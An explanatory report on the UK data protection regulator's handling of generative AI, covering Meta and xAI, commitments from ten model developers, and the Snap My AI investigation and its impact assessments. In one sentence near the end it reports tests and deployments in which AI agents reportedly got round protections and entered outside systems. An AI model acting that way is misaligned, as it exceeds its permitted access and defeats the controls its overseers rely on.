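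The argument that confidentiality encourages candour has some force when companies volunteer information, but less when the regulator can compel an answer, as Almond had just reminded OpenAI and Google it could. Section 132 does not stop the companies from publishing their own replies. Unless they do, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI handed over its list of training sources or whether the ICO considered OpenAI's balancing test adequate.

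### Joint statements and foreign scrapers

The ICO also worked with regulators abroad. On 21 June 2023, six days after the letters, the data protection authorities of the G7 countries issued a non-binding joint statement on generative AI. They listed concerns that overlapped heavily with the ICO's requests, including the legal authority for using personal data (especially children's), attacks that extract training data, the accuracy of outputs, and people's ability to exercise their rights. Italy's Garante also signed, so it and the ICO agreed on the problems even though they had chosen quite different ways to handle them.

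In August the ICO and eleven other data protection authorities, including those of Canada and Australia, issued a statement on data scraping, aimed mainly at social media companies and other websites that host personal data. The authorities said these companies had to protect personal data from unlawful scraping, even if it was publicly visible, and suggested measures such as limiting how many pages an account can visit. These measures could make scraping harder, but the statement did little about data that developers had already copied.

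In October 2023 someone asked the ICO how and when it was enforcing the law against OpenAI, Microsoft and Google for scraping personal data to build LLMs. The ICO (2023) replied on 16 November, citing the August statement, its provisional action against Snap and Almond's two publications. None of these was enforcement against a company for scraping training data. Two days earlier, slides for data protection practitioners had described the ICO as "engaging with the most strategically important firms", which was a more accurate description of its dealings with the developers.

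A month before that answer, the First-tier Tribunal had overturned the ICO's fine on Clearview AI, an American company that scraped billions of faces from the web for its facial recognition service. The UK GDPR applies to an organisation outside the UK if it offers goods or services to people in the UK, or if its processing relates to monitoring their behaviour there. The tribunal accepted that Clearview's processing was connected with monitoring, but held that its activity fell outside the law's scope because its customers were foreign law enforcement and national security bodies and their contractors.

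The ruling would have been little use to OpenAI or Google, which offered their chatbots to the British public and did not depend on foreign police forces for customers. It was a greater concern for the ICO where a foreign company scrapes British people's data but sells nothing in Britain. In October 2025 the Upper Tribunal ruled for the ICO on the main points and sent the case back to the lower tribunal. It held that monitoring can include automatically collecting and storing data for later use, and that a private company is not exempt from the law just because its customers are foreign states. The ICO's legal reach is wider than it seemed in 2023, though it may still struggle to collect a fine from a company with no money or staff in the UK.

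### Open Rights Group's complaint

In June 2024 Meta paused its announced plan to train its models on Facebook and Instagram users' data without asking for consent. In July Open Rights Group, the campaign that had criticised the ICO's use of reprimands, complained to the ICO, warning that no binding measure would stop Meta from resuming. On 13 September Meta announced that it would go ahead in the UK.

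The group accuses the ICO of leaving an "enforcement gap" between Britain and the EU, which had nearly the same data protection rules. *The ICO is leaving an AI enforcement gap in the UK* (delli Santi, 2024) compares the treatment of three companies. Meta's plan remained suspended in the EU. X had signed an undertaking to stop using EU data for its AI after the Irish regulator took it to court. LinkedIn had not tried to train on EU users' data, though it had started training on UK users' data before putting its plans on hold.

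Delli Santi attributed the ICO's inaction partly to the risk of litigation. A company can appeal against an ICO order, but people who complain to the ICO have very limited means of challenging a decision not to act, so the regulator risks expensive litigation if it enforces the law and very little if it doesn't. He argued that by neither approving the training nor stopping it, the ICO also avoided an open disagreement with EU regulators about legitimate interests. He wanted Parliament to give the ICO a duty to investigate infringements and to let a tribunal examine its responses to complaints.

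The ICO had answered the complaint two weeks before his article. O'Callaghan (2024), in *ICO response to ORG complaint against Meta and AI*, wrote that Meta had paused the training in June at the ICO's request and had then made it simpler for users to object. The training would cover only users aged 18 and over. He stressed that the ICO had not given "regulatory approval" and that Meta had to show it was complying. He was confident in the approach and offered ORG a meeting.

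Delli Santi attributes Meta's pause to pressure from EU regulators, while O'Callaghan attributes it to the ICO's request. The ICO and EU regulators were both pressing Meta that month, so both accounts may be right. The ICO can fairly claim credit for a simpler objection process, but users still had to object to something that Open Rights Group thought needed their consent.

The comparison with X was a little unfair to the ICO. Delli Santi wrote that the ICO had been silent. It had said nothing in public, but in February it had asked X for its Grok assessments. The ICO released that request three weeks after his article, so he can hardly be blamed for missing it.

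The gap has since narrowed. Meta began training on EU users' public posts in May 2025, after the Irish regulator had obtained changes and a German court had refused to stop it. People in the EU thus got about eight more months and some extra safeguards, but not a permanent ban. delli Santi's point about incentives still stands, and complaining to the ICO has become less useful. Erdos (2025), in *The UK Information Commissioner's Annual Report 2024-25*, calculated that the share of people who got no response to a data protection complaint within three months rose from about 15 per cent to 70 per cent in a year. Complaints rose by only 6.5 per cent. These figures cover every kind of data protection complaint, so they show a general problem at the ICO, not a reluctance to act on AI.

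### The commitments of October 2026

On 8 October 2026, eight days after replacing the ICO, the Information Commission announced that ten developers of foundation models had made or promised changes. Foundation models are large general-purpose models, including LLMs, that companies adapt for many products. DIGIT's *ICO Secures Better Data Protection from AI Developers* (2026) lists the companies: OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Apple, Anthropic, Cohere, Stability AI and DeepSeek. The changes are meant to clarify the companies' privacy information, help people exercise their rights and make assessments of safeguards tougher.

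Anthropic, for example, updated its privacy policy for people who don't use its products, to explain why it processes their data at different stages of developing a model. Apple said it would add details to its privacy documents and its legitimate interests assessment, covering the purposes of processing training data, its safety measures and its filters for excluding data, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course*. These changes to documents could help someone find out what a company does with their data, but they do not remove any data from a training set. The ICO says it is monitoring whether the companies keep their promises.

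The programme is at best indirectly linked to the letters Almond sent three years earlier, and there is no public evidence that it began as a follow-up to them. Stan (2026) reports in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* that the ICO set up the programme in 2025 and chose eleven companies by their risk of breaking the rules, their UK market share and their use of higher-risk training data. She describes two years of scrutiny, which goes back to about the end of 2024. OpenAI and Google were in both rounds, and the ICO had kept talking to them in between, so officials probably used what they had learned from the first round.

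An earlier claim of success also omits OpenAI and Google. In January 2026, the ICO said in *We're influencing change to AI products and services* (2026) that its engagement had led to changes in generative AI products from Microsoft, LinkedIn and Meta. It said that an estimated 18 million AI users in the UK would benefit, which seems generous because that is its estimate of all AI users in the country. If the 2023 letters had led to changes at OpenAI or Google by then, the ICO would have had good reason to mention them.

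In the October announcement, the regulator conceded that current training practices "present technical challenges" for compliance with data protection law, and said it was raising the matter with the government. Special category data is the clearest case. Jameson notes that broad scraping is likely to collect some, but that none of the conditions for using it fits model development neatly. The EU's data protection regulators have proposed, in draft guidelines, that incidental collection may escape the strict prohibition in some cases if a developer meets four conditions. In June 2023 Almond said there could be "no excuse" for ignoring risks before a product's release. By 2026 the regulator still expected developers to comply, but accepted that the difficulty lay partly in how the law fits the technology.

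The ICO paused its work with xAI, the eleventh company, after opening a formal investigation into xAI and X over the use of personal data to make sexualised images of real people with Grok. Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk’s xAI Faces Second UK Probe for Grok Sexualized Images* (2026) dates the investigation to 3 February.

The regulator is also asking questions again, this time about AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. It has contacted OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about recent tests and deployments in which agents reportedly got round protections and entered outside systems. *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* (Poireault, 2026) adds that the regulator asked developers, users and other experts to submit evidence on agents by 20 November.

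## What happened when the ICO investigated Snap's My AI?

In October 2023 the ICO provisionally concluded that Snap had launched My AI without properly assessing the risks to its users. It closed the case in May 2024 without a penalty, after Snap had rewritten its assessment. This was the ICO's first investigation into the use of generative AI, as Hardy and Allnutt noted in *ICO concludes its first investigation against GenAI use* (2024). My AI runs on OpenAI's technology, so the case was about a company that puts someone else's LLM into its own product. It mostly concerned the DPIA, one of Almond's eight subjects. Much more is public about this case than about the ICO's dealings with OpenAI and Google, because the ICO published its *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024), which is about 60 pages long.

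### What My AI does with a question

Snap used the same example in its first four DPIAs: a Snapchat user asks where to find the best Mexican food in town. The question then goes through these steps:

1. Snap sends the question to OpenAI with the user's earlier queries, a marker showing whether the user is under 18, and the user's city if they have given Snapchat access to their location. It adds its own instructions on how My AI should reply.
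2. OpenAI's model uses all of this to write an answer, such as a few local restaurants.
3. Snap checks the answer against a list of terms. If it finds one, the user gets an error message instead.
4. Snap also runs its own model to detect whether the user may want to buy something, which a question about restaurants probably suggests. If so, it sends Microsoft the query, the answer, the user's age group, an identifier and technical details such as the IP address. Microsoft supplies an advertisement, which appears in My AI's reply.

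Microsoft's contract forbids the company from using the identifier to profile users or target them with advertisements elsewhere. But Snap itself extracts keywords from queries to help choose advertisements across its service. It also writes summaries of past conversations, called "Memories", so that My AI can refer to them later. Snap keeps the conversations until the user deletes them or closes the account.

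Snap had described My AI internally as an "AI best friend", and users might tell it about their health and love lives as they would a friend. The ICO cited a log of problems with My AI's responses from spring 2023 as evidence that Snap was processing data on users' ethnic origin and sexual orientation.

### Snap's refusal to share its DPIA

Snap began considering a generative AI feature in January 2023. It launched My AI for subscribers to Snapchat+, its paid service, on 27 February, three days after the date on its first DPIA. In March it asked the ICO for a meeting and put My AI on the draft agenda. The meeting took place on 20 April, the day after Snap made the chatbot available to all its UK users.

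After the meeting, the ICO asked Snap for its answers to the eight blog questions, and in May it also asked for the DPIA. Snap declined to share the DPIA, calling it a "live document" that it was still updating. It offered to answer the questions first and see whether that satisfied the ICO. Snap was thus able to offer answers to voluntary questions in place of a document that the law required it to have.

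On 19 May, the ICO served an information notice demanding every version of Snap's data protection impact assessment (DPIA) for My AI. Snap sent the fourth version a week later and the first three on 31 May, with parts blacked out that it said were sensitive links to internal systems. The ICO insisted on complete copies and received them on 5 June. On 23 June, it opened a formal investigation and served a second notice for supporting documents, which Snap later said contained its detailed risk assessments.

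In *ICO's Snap My AI decision has lessons for everyone undertaking DPIAs*, the data protection lawyer Ruth Boardman advises companies that it is often better to cooperate informally, because they can withhold very little under a notice. Snap gained about two weeks by refusing, but eventually handed over everything.

### How many users were teenagers?

Snapchat accepts users from the age of 13, and the investigation focused on those under 18. Snap gave the ICO several figures, each for a different group of UK users. The ICO removed the numbers of users from the published decision but left the percentages.

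| Group of UK users | Period | Share aged 13 to 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Daily active Snapchat+ subscribers | March 2023 | About 25.5% |
| Daily users of My AI, while only subscribers had it | 1 March to 18 April 2023 | About 35.5% |
| Monthly active users of My AI | April 2023 | About 13% |
| Daily active users of Snapchat as a whole | Reported in May 2024 | About 14.5% |

In the first weeks, teenagers made up more than a third of My AI's daily users but only a quarter of active subscribers, so they seem to have been keener on it than adults. The April share is much lower because My AI had by then reached the wider user base, although a monthly count is not directly comparable with a daily one. The ICO cited the 25.5 per cent figure to explain its concern about the lack of protection for teenagers. The 35.5 per cent figure would have supported the point better, since it covers people who were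 actually using the chatbot.

Hardy and Allnutt add that some younger children lie about their age to join Snapchat. The percentages probably miss many of them or count them as older than they are.

### The preliminary enforcement notice

On 6 October 2023 the ICO sent a preliminary enforcement notice to the American company Snap Inc. and its British subsidiary, Snap Group Limited. The ICO proposed to order them to stop using UK users' data for My AI until Snap had written a new data protection impact assessment and the ICO had confirmed in writing that it complied. In the meantime, Snap would have had to withdraw the chatbot from its app, which had 21 million monthly users in the UK, according to the ICO's *UK Information Commissioner issues preliminary enforcement notice against Snap* (2023).

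Article 35(7) of the UK GDPR lists four things that a DPIA must contain. The ICO provisionally found fault with Snap on all four, and under Article 36 as well:

- **A description of the processing, Article 35(7)(a):** Snap had not adequately explained how it used queries for advertising, how long it kept each kind of data, or what special category data it was likely to receive. It had also failed to consider public concern about generative AI and what users expected to happen to their location data.
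- **Necessity and proportionality, Article 35(7)(b):** Snap had not considered how a chatbot differs from an ordinary search box, or how that might change what people reveal.
- **Risks to people, Article 35(7)(c):** Snap had not assessed the risks of targeting teenagers with advertising, of processing special category data on a large scale, or of users failing to understand what a new technology did with their data.
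- **Measures to reduce the risks, Article 35(7)(d):** Snap wrote that the risks were "compounded" for teenagers, but its first two DPIAs listed no extra measures for them. It also claimed that its internal policies virtually eliminated the risk of someone tracking conversations, without explaining the policies.
- **Consulting the regulator, Article 36:** Snap had recorded a high remaining risk to teenagers and launched My AI without consulting the ICO.

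The ICO also criticised how Snap handled a notice telling new users of My AI not to share confidential or sensitive information. Snap had counted this notice as a safeguard in its first three DPIAs, but in about May 2023 it moved the instruction to a support page. It did not explain the move in the DPIA, even though users were by then sharing that kind of information.

Edwards said the provisional findings suggested "a worrying failure" by Snap to assess the risks to children and other users before the launch. In the same press release, the ICO warned readers not to conclude that Snap had broken the law. The Stack's *ICO slaps Snap over AI chat* said this combination would frustrate Snap, which is fair, since far more people will remember the criticism than the caveat. Snap replied that My AI had gone through "a robust legal and privacy review process" before its release.

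### The same mistake in four DPIAs

In each of the first four DPIAs, Snap rated harm to teenagers as "probable", its severity as "significant" and the overall risk as "high". It also recorded the residual risk, meaning the risk left after precautions, as "high" and marked it "accepted". Under Article 36, a company must consult the ICO before it starts processing the data if its DPIA indicates a high risk that it has not reduced.

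Snap told the ICO that the residual rating was a clerical error that someone made in the first DPIA and the team copied into the next three without noticing. In a signed witness statement, a senior executive said that the risk to teenagers had been judged medium at meetings held from 22 to 24 February 2023.

The ICO noted "some inconsistency" in the details Snap had given, and pointed out that an important error had remained through four rounds of a process Snap called "careful, thorough and rigorous". It still accepted Snap's explanation and found no breach of Article 36.

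The ICO was generous to Snap. The duty to consult depends on what the DPIA indicates, and all four indicated a high risk, but the ICO relied instead on what Snap had actually concluded at the time. The first two DPIAs also listed no extra measures for teenagers, so readers could not have worked out why the risk to that group had fallen to medium. But the ICO had evidence from an executive in the style of a sworn statement, and apparently nothing that contradicted it, so a finding against Snap might have been hard to defend on appeal. Other companies can learn more from Boardman's suggestion to set up an automatic check on any DPIA that records a high residual risk.

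### The fifth DPIA

Snap replied to the notice in writing on 3 November 2023 and sent the ICO a fifth DPIA on 22 November. On 14 December, Snap's executives and lawyers argued their case in person at the ICO's offices, a step Boardman calls "somewhat unusual".

The new DPIA set out step by step what Snap, OpenAI and Microsoft each did with a query, who had access to the data and how long they kept it. Snap now gave user numbers instead of referring readers to its data science team. Snap identified seven risks. The ICO's notice had already raised some of them, but Snap also considered whether teenagers might become isolated by relying on My AI for emotional support, and whether users might reveal information about other people. Snap went through the 15 standards of the Children's code separately.

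For each risk, Snap used a matrix that the ICO recommends. The company judges how likely the harm is and how severe it would be, and combines the two into an overall risk. It then lists its precautions and estimates the residual risk. Take the risk that teenagers would not understand how My AI used their data:

- **Likelihood:** probable, because the technology was new and teenagers were unlikely to be familiar with it.
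- **Severity:** significant, because they might misjudge what using My AI involved and be less likely to exercise their rights.
- **Overall risk:** high.
- **Precautions:** clearer information, including a first-use notice that teenagers could follow.
- **Residual risk:** low.

Snap's earlier DPIAs gave one-word ratings without reasons. Snap now gave its reasoning and described precautions it had considered and rejected. This is an improvement because others can check the reasoning and disagree with it.

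It is a lot to expect better explanations to lower the risk from high to low, since many teenagers will tap through a notice without reading it, and the ICO cited no test of whether they understood this one. The ratings are also hard to compare, because Snap rated the risk from special category data as probable and significant too, but gave it an overall rating of medium. Snap may have meant that it would probably receive such data and that harm was less likely, but the published decision doesn't explain the difference.

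The ICO did not have to agree with Snap's ratings. It cited a High Court ruling that a DPIA requires reasonable judgment after reasonable enquiry, and that a company fails if its approach is demonstrably false or clearly lacking. Under that test, a company can comply even if its conclusion is doubtful, provided it has considered the matter properly.

### What the decision settled

Almond signed the decision on 21 May 2024. The ICO found that the fifth DPIA complied with Article 35 as of 22 November 2023 and that Snap had not broken Article 36. It also accepted that Snap Inc. was the only controller, though it had provisionally treated the British subsidiary as one too. UK law still applied because the American company operated through an establishment in Britain and offered My AI to people there. The ICO therefore had no grounds for the enforcement notice it had proposed.

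The ICO made no formal finding on whether the DPIAs in force at launch had broken Article 35. Its finding of non-infringement under that article covers only the fifth DPIA, although Pinsent Masons' *Snapchat case a blueprint for regulator engagement on AI* describes the outcome as a finding of no infringement of Articles 35 or 36, and the ICO's own heading, "Findings of Non-Infringement", could be read the same way. For almost nine months after the launch, Snap relied on earlier assessments whose treatment of risk the ICO called "cursory". As Boardman explains, the ICO could no longer issue an enforcement notice once Snap complied, but compliance did not rule out fines or reprimands for past conduct.

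The ICO also did not rule on the wider legality of My AI. Snap cited consent, contract and legitimate interests as its lawful bases, and the ICO checked only that the DPIA included them. It did not decide whether Snap kept data for too long, or whether Snap was right that people would "if anything" be more tentative with My AI than with a search engine.

A German court has since ruled on some of these issues, in a case that the Federation of German Consumer Organisations brought against Snap Group Limited in March 2024. On 17 September 2026, in *33 O 120/24* (2026), Cologne's regional court (Landgericht Köln) barred the company from using personal data from My AI for advertising without a legal basis, in the way its first-use notice described. According to Rijo (2026), in *Snap faces up to 250,000 euros per breach over My AI*, the court can impose a penalty of up to €250,000 for each breach,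 and it drew on written statements from two German data protection authorities.

The judges' view of users was almost the opposite of Snap's. Föhlisch, in *LG Köln*, quotes their finding that My AI's opening message encouraged people to give it personal information. They held that Snap needed explicit consent to process sensitive data, even if users had volunteered it. A support page advising against sharing such data was not enough, because it was only advice and most users would never see it. The judges also said that teenagers were less aware of the danger than adults. Snap Group Limited argued that its American parent was the controller, as the ICO had accepted, but it still lost the case.

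The judgment does not bind anyone in Britain. It is also not yet final, and Snap plans to contest it, according to Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *Snapchat darf KI-Chatdaten nicht einfach für Werbung nutzen* (2026). Still, the British and EU rules were nearly identical when the ICO decided its case, so the ICO could have asked the same questions about consent and advertising.

### Was it a let-off?

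The trade press thought Snap had been let off. Decision Marketing's *ICO steps up GenAI warning despite Snapchat let off* pointed out that the ICO had taken no action against the company. In the ICO's *We warn organisations must not ignore data protection risks* (2024), Almond instead called the investigation "a warning shot for industry" and promised to keep monitoring My AI.

Malcolm Dowden of Pinsent Masons argued that the case strengthened users' protection without the need for sanctions, and he praised Snap's "proactive and constructive engagement". The praise fits Snap's conduct in November 2023 better than in May. Snap had approached the ICO first, but it then refused to hand over its DPIA until the ICO used its legal powers, and produced an adequate one only after the ICO had threatened to take My AI off the British market.

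The threat led Snap to make changes. In December 2023 it put the warning about sensitive information back into the first-use notice, where users would see it. By February 2024 parents could switch My AI off on a teenager's account. Snap also admitted that its assessment "could have been more clearly documented". According to *What's Happening With ICO's Investigation Into Snapchat's 'My AI'?*, Snap told Turner that it had changed its procedures worldwide, but only Snap's own statement supports this. If it is true, Snap's next product may get a proper assessment before launch, which would matter more than the paperwork for My AI.

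Snap had described some of the other improvements before it wrote the fifth DPIA. That document lists age-appropriate answers and parents' ability to see whether a teenager was using My AI among its child-specific measures, but Snap had already told The Stack about both in October. Nothing in the ICO's decision indicates that Snap stopped sending queries to OpenAI or Microsoft, or that the chatbot was ever unavailable in Britain.

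Concern about young users continued after the case. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission referred to the Justice Department a complaint about My AI's alleged risks and harms to young people, according to the FTC's *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission In the Matter of Snap, Inc* (2025).

On balance, the ICO changed how Snap documented the risks and won a few useful protections for teenagers, but it let Snap off for the launch itself. A published reprimand would have cost Snap no money and left My AI running, but it would have made clear to other companies whether they could launch first and write an adequate DPIA nine months later.
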